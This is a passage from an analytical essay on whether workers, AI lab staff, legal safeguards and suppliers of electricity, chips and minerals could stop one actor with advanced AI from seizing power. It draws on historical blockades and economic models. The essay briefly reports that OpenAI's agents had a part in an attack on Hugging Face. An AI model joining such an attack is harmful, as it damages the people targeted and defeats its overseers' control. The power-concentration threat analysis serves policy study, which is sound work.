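People who do physical work may keep their leverage for a while. Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than AGI, and Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run. Mass production could bring that below $1, but robots that match humans at every task would require much better technology. Until then, dockers and electricians could bring a country to a halt, even if AI had replaced most office workers. Their leverage also depends on which physical jobs AI takes over first. If machines could fight before they could repair power lines, a ruler could use them to force the electricians back to work.

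Legal limits could help if governments and companies build them into AI systems early. Forethought recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that no single person control enough military AI to stage one, and that armies buy from several independent suppliers. A head of state could try to remove such rules, but Davidson and his co-authors point out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself.

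A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 tested this idea. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A government that can't rewrite a contract can still punish the supplier and look for another. Having several suppliers protects an army against one company's secret loyalties, but it also makes it easier to find a company that sets fewer conditions.

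Rival generals, ministers and company heads who do not know which of them would win a struggle for power all benefit from rules that stop anyone from seizing it. Forethought also hopes that many of them would try to seize power only if they happened to find an easy opportunity, in which case even removable safeguards would prevent most attempts. The first argument is more convincing while power is fairly evenly divided, because a leader who already has the best AI has a good idea of who is likely to win.

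### What the staff of AI companies can refuse

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how powerful a united workforce can be. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the board left.

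The threat was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire all the employees and OpenAI could not easily have replaced them. But the employees used their leverage to restore a leader, against the only body with the formal power to dismiss him. Many also hoped to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put in doubt. They were more like the followers La Boétie describes, who profit from their ruler, than like a coalition that restrains him.

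Staff instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They made the request in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. In the text given in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They sought government support because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

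On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories, which then had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported a higher total and noted that senior executives had signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and that the statement did not call for a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told a podcast after the attack on Hugging Face that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

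The statement is therefore weak evidence that staff can restrain their employers, since some of those employers supported it and it contained no threat of a walkout. It shows that people at rival companies can organise around a shared concern. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had done so in the Pentagon dispute, when they urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. If researchers at all the leading companies refused the same work at once, no company would fall behind the others as a result. This would remove the main reason each company gives for not slowing down alone.

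How long such a refusal would matter depends on how much research AI can do without the people who refuse. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

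These figures come from the companies, which benefit when investors believe their AI is highly capable. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Even if the figures are accurate, a walkout by Anthropic's entire staff would probably have badly disrupted its research in the summer of 2026, because the company would have lost the people who led most of that research and those who supervised Claude's share.

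If AI lets each researcher do twice as much, a company can lose half of its researchers in a partial walkout and still do as much research as before. More people must therefore join a walkout before it slows the company's research, and those who join take a greater risk because rival companies that have also automated their research may not want to hire them. OpenAI's employees were in the opposite position in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave and another employer was ready to hire them.

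Staff can also expose wrongdoing, which may take only one person. But that person has to see the wrongdoing, and might not if AI systems did all the work. Forethought therefore recommends legal protection for whistleblowers. It also recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all of it. A company could later abolish those jobs to save money, so employees have the best chance of getting lasting guarantees while their employer still needs them.

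## When a missing resource limits power and when cleverness replaces it

A ruler who has replaced soldiers and staff with machines still needs fuel, metals and electricity, which other people may be able to cut off. Premise 4 is that he could not replace what they withhold. This is true of only some resources, and for many of them it is true only until someone builds a substitute.

### What makes a resource vital

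A vital resource is an input without which an actor's output or military power falls sharply and which the actor cannot replace in the time it has. Four tests help to identify one:

- How far does output fall without it? An army without fuel stops, while an army without coffee only complains.
- How easily can the actor replace it, either with something else or with a technique that uses less of it?
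- How few people control it? The more suppliers there are, the harder it is for them to withhold it together.
- How long would the actor's stocks last, compared with the time it needs to find and build a replacement?

Suppliers of a resource have little power over an actor unless the resource is essential, nothing can replace it, and they can withhold it. Air meets the first two conditions, for example, but nobody can withhold it.

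Control can mean owning a resource, having it on one's territory or being able to keep others from it. Before the First World War, Chile produced nearly all the world's natural nitrate, an ingredient of fertiliser and explosives. German companies owned some of the works, the deposits lay on Chilean territory, and the British navy could stop the ships carrying the nitrate. Owners could count on courts to enforce their rights in peacetime, but once war began, Germany's access to Chilean nitrate depended on the British navy. According to Premise 2, the others hold more resources than the single actor, but property they cannot defend or deliver helps them little in a conflict.

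### How a scarce input caps output

Economists often use this formula to describe how two inputs combine:

Y = [aA^ρ + (1 − a)R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the amount of cognitive work, R is the amount of the resource, and a is the weight of cognitive work, between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how strongly producers shift towards an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are poor substitutes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) assumes this about labour and capital. It also shows that the formula can describe a whole economy even if each firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions.

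Suppose that a = 0.5, ρ = −1 and R = 1, so that Y = 2A/(A + 1). One unit of cognitive work then gives an output of 1, ten units give 1.82, a thousand give 1.998, and no amount gives more than 2. Similarly, a bakery with one sack of flour a day may gain from a second baker, but a thousandth would add almost nothing.

For any negative ρ, output has a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ) times R. Its height depends heavily on ρ, as these results for a = 0.5 and R = 1 show:

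| ρ | Elasticity | Output if A = 10 | Output if A = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

(At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = √(AR).)

When ρ is −0.25, a thousandfold increase in cognitive work raises output only about halfway to the ceiling. An actor could therefore become very powerful before the shortage stopped it. Nobody knows the right value for advanced AI. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a single fixed value of ρ for human and AI labour, which the paper describes as quite simplified. In practice, substitution usually becomes easier with time, because engineers need time to redesign machines and factories.

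Cleverness can also raise the ceiling by getting more use from each unit of the resource. If an AI system doubled that use, the ceiling in the first example would rise from 2 to 4. The possible gain depends on the resource. Engineers have cut the electricity needed for a calculation by a factor of many millions since the 1940s, but making a given explosive always takes at least as much nitrogen as its molecules contain.

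Under the formula, a blockade can reduce a cleverer actor's output by a larger percentage than a less clever actor's. With ρ = −1, halving the resource reduces output by a third for an actor with A = 1, but by half for an actor with A = 1,000, because the cleverer actor already has plenty of everything else. With ρ = 0.5, the same cut reduces the cleverer actor's output by less than 2%.

The value of ρ also determines how income is divided. In a competitive market with ρ = −1 and A = 1,000, the owners of the resource would receive 99.9% of all income, because abundance would make cognitive work nearly worthless. With ρ = 0.5, 97% would go to the suppliers of cognitive work. Christiano's scenario, in which a company with AI research capacity suddenly owns most of the world's wealth, is plausible only if AI can do without most of what other people own.

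### Weak links in the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They started from the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors that improve quickly, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones grow. Growth may therefore depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Software, for example, makes up about 2% of American output. If a = 0.02 and ρ = −1, even unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer.

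Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster, but the tasks people still do are weak links that hold growth back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of these weak links have been automated.

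Growth forecasts vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) highlights Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and their fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13% a year by then. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), mainly from expecting automation sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

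Even the low forecasts would not show that a shortage of materials will restrain a single actor. The weak links in these models are largely tasks that people do, and an AI that could do nearly all human work would remove many of them. Physical inputs would remain, but how much they would limit output is a separate question.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if compute is finite, people may keep some jobs because automating them costs too much, but if compute grows without limit, they keep them only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate. A coalition that withholds a resource is nearly always relying on substitutes being too expensive or arriving too late, rather than being impossible.

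Weak links can also help the attacker. Jones warns that damage to one link in a chain can do great harm, for example when someone uses AI to hack the financial system. A coalition with a complex economy may have many more such links than a single actor.

### Nitrogen from the air

In 1903 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned that a country able to stop exports from Chile's few harbours could leave its opponent "almost incapable of fighting". Explosives manufacturers needed nitric acid, which they made mainly from Chilean nitrate. Germany used 222,500 tons of nitrogen in various compounds in 1913, of which Chile supplied 116,000 tons and German gasworks 92,000 (Travis 2015, *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*).

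Only 4,000 tons came from a new method, the Haber–Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia. The process needs high temperatures, a pressure of around 200 atmospheres and a catalyst. The chemical company BASF had opened the first full-scale plant at Oppau in September 1913, less than a year before the war.

German stocks of nitrate were small. The army captured more than 20,000 tons of Chilean nitrate at Antwerp, but Germany had used that much every ten days in peacetime. On 8 December 1914, the British navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, which ended direct shipments from Chile. By May 1915, BASF was turning ammonia into concentrated nitric acid for explosives. By the end of the war, BASF's plants at Oppau and Leuna were making 650 tons of ammonia a day. This was a rate of about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year, two-thirds more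 than Germany had received from Chile in 1913.

Besides using the Haber–Bosch process, manufacturers could obtain ammonia from cyanamide, which they made by heating calcium carbide with nitrogen. Travis reports that munitions production relied heavily on the cyanamide works for much of the war. In 1918 Hoechst, which used a lot of cyanamide, still made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, compared with BASF's 140. Bastias Saavedra, in *Nitrate*, cites a judgement that without synthetic nitrogen a shortage of munitions would have cost Germany the war by 1915. If so, cyanamide did much to prevent that defeat.

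This is the best historical case of cleverness replacing a vital resource, but most of the clever work was done before the blockade. In July 1909, the chemist Fritz Haber could show BASF only an apparatus less than a metre high. The company needed four more years, over 2,000 catalyst tests and a new kind of steel vessel to make the process work on a large scale. Germany would have been much less prepared for a blockade in 1909. AI might shorten the research, but building takes time too. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the Leuna plant delivered its first ammonia 11 months after construction began.

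Germany also had plenty of the new inputs, mainly air and coal. When a substitute required something scarce, the chemists had to replace that too. The usual catalyst for making nitric acid was platinum, which came from Russia, by then an enemy, so BASF developed a catalyst from iron and bismuth.

Chile lost Germany as a nitrate customer during the First World War, although it had not joined the Allied blockade. Germany's share of Chile's nitrate sales fell from 33% in 1913 to zero from 1915 onwards, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, and after the war synthetic nitrate displaced Chile's product elsewhere too. Withholding a resource may work only once, because a customer who has paid for a substitute has little reason to return.

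### Fuel from coal

Germany tried to repeat this success with oil. Krammer's *Fueling the Third Reich* (1978) explains that the Haber–Bosch process had taught German industry how to make cheap hydrogen, work at high pressure and use catalysts. By 1921, the chemist Friedrich Bergius had used similar methods to turn coal into liquid fuel by adding hydrogen. In 1936, the Nazi government promised to make Germany completely independent of foreign fuel within 18 months.

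Germany never fully replaced imported oil with synthetic oil. According to *Yearly Production and Consumption* on Panzerworld, a hobby site that draws on American wartime surveys, synthetic production rose from 1.6 million tons in 1938 to 5.7 million in 1943, while imports fell from 5.0 million to 2.8 million. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found that conquest had given Germany access to virtually all the materials that had been scarce, except oil and rubber.

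Knowing how to make a substitute was only a small part of making enough of it. Fuel was harder to replace than nitrate partly because of the amounts involved. The 5.7 million tons of synthetic fuel weighed nearly 30 times as much as a year's nitrogen from Oppau and Leuna at their peak, and each ton of fuel took several tons of coal to make.

The new plants were also easy to find. The official report *German Oil Production* shows that those using Bergius's method made the vast majority of Germany's aviation fuel. At the end of 1943, Germany had 440,000 tons of aviation fuel in stock, enough for about three months. The Allies began sustained bombing of the plants in May 1944. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* reports that only about 15% of the bombs hit their targets. Even so, synthetic production of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in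 April to 5,000 in September.

One of the main targets was Leuna, where a fuel plant had been added to the ammonia works. BASF had chosen the site in 1916 partly because French bombers could not reach it. Making its own fuel had reduced Germany's dependence on foreign oil, but left it relying more on a few large factories that its enemies could destroy.

### The oil embargo against Japan

Japan had hardly any oil of its own, and the United States supplied about 80% of what it used. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets. Britain and the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, took similar steps, and these measures together stopped nearly all of Japan's oil imports. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt intended a near-total cutoff.

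Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. Its leaders could give up most of their conquests in China, wait while the fuel ran down, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They decided to seize the oilfields, and on 7 December they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering.

Japan had enough oil in stock to start a war but not enough to delay one, so its navy would never again be as useful as it was in 1941. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and some officers already wanted the Indies, so the embargo did not create its ambitions, but it made waiting look more dangerous than war.

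The attack gained Japan the oilfields, but American submarines sank the tankers carrying the oil home, and by 1945 almost none was arriving. Cutting off Japan's oil did eventually cripple it, but only after more than three years of a war that the cutoff had helped to provoke. A coalition that cuts off an AI-equipped state should therefore expect that state to try to take what it needs, and should be able to stop it.

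### When skill nearly beat output

Germany and Japan both went to war with much larger economies. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, estimated the output of the great powers in billions of dollars at 1990 prices:

| Year | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,629 | 686 | 2.4 |
| 1941 | 1,798 | 911 | 2.0 |
| 1942 | 1,862 | 903 | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 2,064 | 895 | 2.3 |
| 1944 | 2,325 | 748 | 3.1 |
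| 1945 | 2,342 | 466 | 5.0 |

These figures reflect Harrison's later correction of an error in Soviet output. They also include the United States and the Soviet Union among the Allies from the start, although neither joined until 1941.

The larger side won the Second World War, as premise 2 would suggest, but its size hardly seemed to matter for the first few years. Harrison argues that German and Japanese leaders treated the quality of their forces as a substitute for industrial output, and that it was almost decisive. Their forces used skill and surprise to defeat one opponent after another before the rest had mobilised. When they failed to win quickly, the Allies had time to use their factories, and from 1942 to 1944 they built about five tanks for every one the Axis built. An actor with superior AI might have a larger advantage in skill than Germany had, and might need to keep it for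 only a short time.

The Axis powers also expected conquest to make them stronger. If the territories each side held in 1942 had still produced as much as before the war, the Allies would have outproduced the Axis by only 1.3 to 1. But output fell wherever the Axis powers conquered. Germany extracted 30 to 40% of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the poor farming regions of eastern Europe that it had invaded for their resources. A conqueror with robots would depend less on the skill and obedience of the people it occupied, so future coalitions may not benefit from the same fall in output.

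Relying on imports does not always make a country weak. Britain bought much of its food and fuel abroad, as Italy and Japan did, but it avoided major breakdowns in supply because it was richer and better organised and the Allies kept its sea routes open. Italy and Japan lost their imports, which Harrison considers the main obstacle to their mobilisation. The Soviet Union's output in 1942 was only about 70% of Germany's, yet it survived by devoting about three-fifths of its income to the war and accepting Allied aid.

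### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut their output and banned sales to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries that had supported Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. By January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. The producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974, although Israel still held most of the land it had occupied in 1967.

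The ban on particular countries failed almost at once because oil companies sent those countries oil from elsewhere and delivered Arab oil to other customers. The damage came from the cut in total output, which hurt friendly importers as well as hostile ones. Some producers, including Iraq and non-Arab Iran, also refused to take part and kept selling.

Over the next decade, the importers made themselves much harder to threaten. In 1974 a group of rich countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks, later set at 90 days of net imports. Companies developed oilfields in Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea. OPEC, the main group of exporters, produced about half of the world's oil in 1973 but less than a third in 1985. Power stations switched from oil to coal, gas and uranium, and new American cars went nearly twice as far on a gallon.

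Researchers returned to the German methods of making fuel from coal, and Krammer wrote his history as part of one such project. Most countries found these methods too expensive. South Africa used them anyway because its government feared other countries would cut off its oil over apartheid. An actor that expects a blockade may pay for a substitute that would be too expensive if it could count on buying the resource at market prices.

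The oil price did not collapse until 1986, mainly because the importers had to wait for new oilfields and power stations to open and for drivers to replace their old cars. A lack of ideas had little to do with the delay, since nuclear reactors, small cars and offshore drilling all existed in 1973.

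## Electricity, chips and minerals: who holds what AI needs

An AI developer needs chips, electricity to run them, and minerals for both the chips and the power equipment. Other people could withhold any of these today, but the shortages would take effect at very different speeds. A data centre without power stops once its batteries and generators run out, whereas a developer that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years. A mineral shortage would take effect even more slowly, because manufacturers can use up their stocks before they have to make fewer chips.

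It also matters whether an input is natural or manufactured, because a rival with enough time and skill can copy a factory but not an ore deposit. Most of the control over what AI needs comes from factories, even for minerals.

### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17% from about 415 in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Demand from data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50%. The world's total electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would be only about 3% of the world's electricity demand.

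The difficulty is getting enough electricity to one place. IEA (2025) estimated that the largest data centre then under construction would use as much electricity as 2 million households, or 20 times as much as a typical large data centre. Such a site is easy to find and, like the German fuel plant at Leuna, easy to attack. The IEA reports that data centres have already become targets in conflict zones.

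A foreign coalition cannot simply cut off electricity to a large country that generates its own. But that country's government or grid operator can cut off a company, and shortages can hold a company back even if nobody refuses to supply it. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with delays measured in years.

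Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity from gas on site. About a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building when the IEA checked satellite images. To keep the supply reliable, each site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its data centre will use. Gas turbines are scarce because orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA thinks on-site gas might provide 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. If that capacity ran constantly, it would supply about 14 to 25% of the electricity the agency expects data centres to use. The sites would still need gas, which someone else usually delivers by pipeline.

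Gains in efficiency can make up for some lost electricity. In recent years, the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold every year. If that continued, a developer that lost 90% of its electricity could be doing the same tasks again a year later. But its rivals would have improved too, and new uses of AI, such as long reasoning or agents working on their own, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple question.

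### Advanced chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. ASML took about two decades to turn the idea into a machine chipmakers could use in mass production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

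TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses ASML's machines to make about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, by common estimates from 2024 and 2025. It is somewhat easier to replace than ASML, because Samsung and Intel own EUV machines too. But even experienced chipmakers take years to build a plant. TSMC began work on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached mass production there in late 2024.

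AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. In 2025 nearly all of it came from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and an American one, Micron. The IEA expects the current shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, so a new supplier would probably take years to make much difference.

These manufactured inputs score highly on three of the four tests for a vital resource: output depends heavily on them, substitutes are poor and few people control them. They score lower on the fourth because chips last. Suppose suppliers cut off a developer that has been doubling its number of chips every year. Two years later, it has only a quarter of the chips it had planned to have, but it can still run everything it ran on the day of the cutoff.

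### Minerals

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets for motors, missiles and factory machinery. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in specialised chips and optical parts. They also need helium to cool silicon wafers during manufacture, and high-purity quartz for the crucibles in which suppliers melt silicon. The replacement times below are rough because they depend on how much a government is willing to pay.

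| Input | Main holder | Share | Date of figure | Time to build a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth refining | China | 91% | 2026 | 5 to 10 years |
| Rare-earth magnets | China | 94% | 2026 | 2 to 3 years per factory |
| Gallium | China | about 98% | 2024 | 1 to 3 years |
| Germanium | China | about 60% | 2024 | 1 to 3 years |
| High-purity quartz | Mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina | 70 to 90% | 2024 | Several years |
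| Helium | United States and Qatar | about three-quarters | 2024 | 5 years or more |

The rare-earth shares come from Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a reposted market report. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter, similarly puts China's share of refining above 90%.

Quartz and helium are the only materials here whose supply is concentrated mainly because of geology. Many countries have rare-earth ore, but few have plants that can separate the metals. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium comes mostly from zinc smelters and coal ash. Companies outside China stopped making gallium because the Chinese product was cheaper, and they could start again.

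Stockpiles, substitutes and recycling limit the power of even a monopoly on a natural material. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine. They began to reopen within weeks, and manufacturers had enough quartz in stock to avoid a chip shortage. In a longer stoppage, manufacturers could use synthetic quartz, which costs more. Helium is harder to store because it leaks, but factories can capture and reuse much of it.

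### Control of a hub

A high market share is most useful to a government that can order the supplier to stop selling. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how this power arises. Businesses save money by using the same intermediary as everyone else, so trade, payments and data end up passing through a few hubs, which gives power to the states where the hubs are. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) uses the term to mean using one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

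Farrell and Newman argue that whoever controls a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect, and watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It served about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016. Banks that lose access to it struggle to make international payments, as Iranian banks did in 2012.

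A state needs legal or physical authority over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it use that authority. The United States could spy on much of the world's internet traffic because the traffic passed through American territory, but it lacked the institutions to make its internet companies cut other countries off. If several states share control of a hub, they have to agree. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers and routes that nobody can cut off a single buyer, as the Arab producers found in 1973.

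ASML fits this theory best, since it has no substitute. The theory also predicts that the targets of coercion will try to develop substitutes. Farrell and Newman noted that the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018. They expected more such responses and warned that global supply chains might break up as states used them for coercion.

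### China's mineral controls

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. Many people saw the ban as retaliation for new American restrictions on chips, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Some of the metal still reached the United States, where imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the following months.

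The controls on rare earths had more effect. From April 2025, Chinese exporters needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including two that make magnets heat-resistant. In May, Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets. In October, China added five more metals and extended its controls to foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. Global Rift points out that the United States had long used the same technique for semiconductors.

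The two governments reached a truce at a summit in South Korea later that month. For one year, China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and the United States suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China's threat to withhold minerals had thus helped it obtain better access to technology.

In November 2026, China extended both suspensions by about two months. On 9 November it extended the suspension of the October controls until 10 January 2027, The Straits Times reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January. The licensing rules of April 2025 remained in force, and so did a ban on exports to American military users, as the analyst Bonnie Glaser told Voice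 of America.

The short extensions let China keep threatening a cutoff without imposing one. This may serve China better than a cutoff, which would push buyers to find other suppliers. China restricted shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and over the next decade Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60%, partly by financing an Australian producer. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the American mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a price nearly twice the market level. The company plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028.

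President Trump predicted in November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China within 10 months. Freedom Bunker called that too optimistic and reported that people expected China to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. Japan's experience supports the slower estimate, although Japan might have moved faster if it had been preparing for a contest over AI.

### American chip controls

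The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the H200 as two generations behind Nvidia's best. The formal policy followed in January. Its conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), included independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on Chinese sales at half the quantity sold to American customers.

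Six months later, in July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had obtained licences but hardly any of the chips had reached China. The Chinese government was now holding them back because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it let in a limited number under its own import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

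By November several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, while around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even if all 10 companies with American approval had received 10,000 each, the total would have been a sixth of the number in storage. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

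China's refusal makes sense if it expects the United States to cut it off again. Companies that could buy H200s freely would buy fewer Chinese chips, leaving Chinese chipmakers with less money and experience with which to improve. Refusing H200s slows China's AI companies but would make the country harder to blockade later. South Africa accepted a similar trade-off when it made fuel from coal for fear of an oil embargo.

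According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared to be free to rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The American export controls therefore made computing more expensive and less convenient for Chinese companies but did not cut off their access.

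The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most sales to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil.

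National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers must keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. These records let the United States monitor the use of computing power as well as restrict access to it. A coalition that wanted to notice a dangerous AI project early would need similar records of who is using large amounts of computing power and where.

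### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

People who run Chinese AI companies say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule of November 2026 "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Both men want to buy more chips, so they have a reason to complain, but Liang was also admitting a weakness to his competitors.

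DeepSeek shows that more efficient training methods could make up for part of the chip shortage. In 2024 it trained its V3 model, which competed with leading American systems, on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export controls. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on many more chips.

Later Chinese models may reveal little about what China could do with its own chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed China to buy those chips. If the study is right, the developers apparently thought the banned hardware was worth the trouble and legal risk, which suggests that the Chinese alternatives were not good enough.

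James reports that Chinese chips have since taken over much of their home market, but this happened while the Chinese government was limiting imports, so their market share is poor evidence of their quality. The size of the open-weight lag does not show how much difference the export controls made, because no one can observe how good Chinese AI would have been without them. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the controls slowed Chinese developers by an unknown amount but did not stop them.

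Export controls may have leaked partly because suppliers wanted to sell. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, had lobbied for months for permission to export the H200. That incentive is weaker during a shortage, so a coalition may find it easiest to keep its suppliers loyal when other customers also want their products. The bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim head, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

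### Supply alliances

No country controls the whole chip supply chain, so a strong blockade needs allies. The most effective restriction on China so far is probably the Dutch government's refusal, since 2019, to let ASML sell EUV machines there. The Netherlands acted under American pressure. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of less advanced chipmaking equipment.

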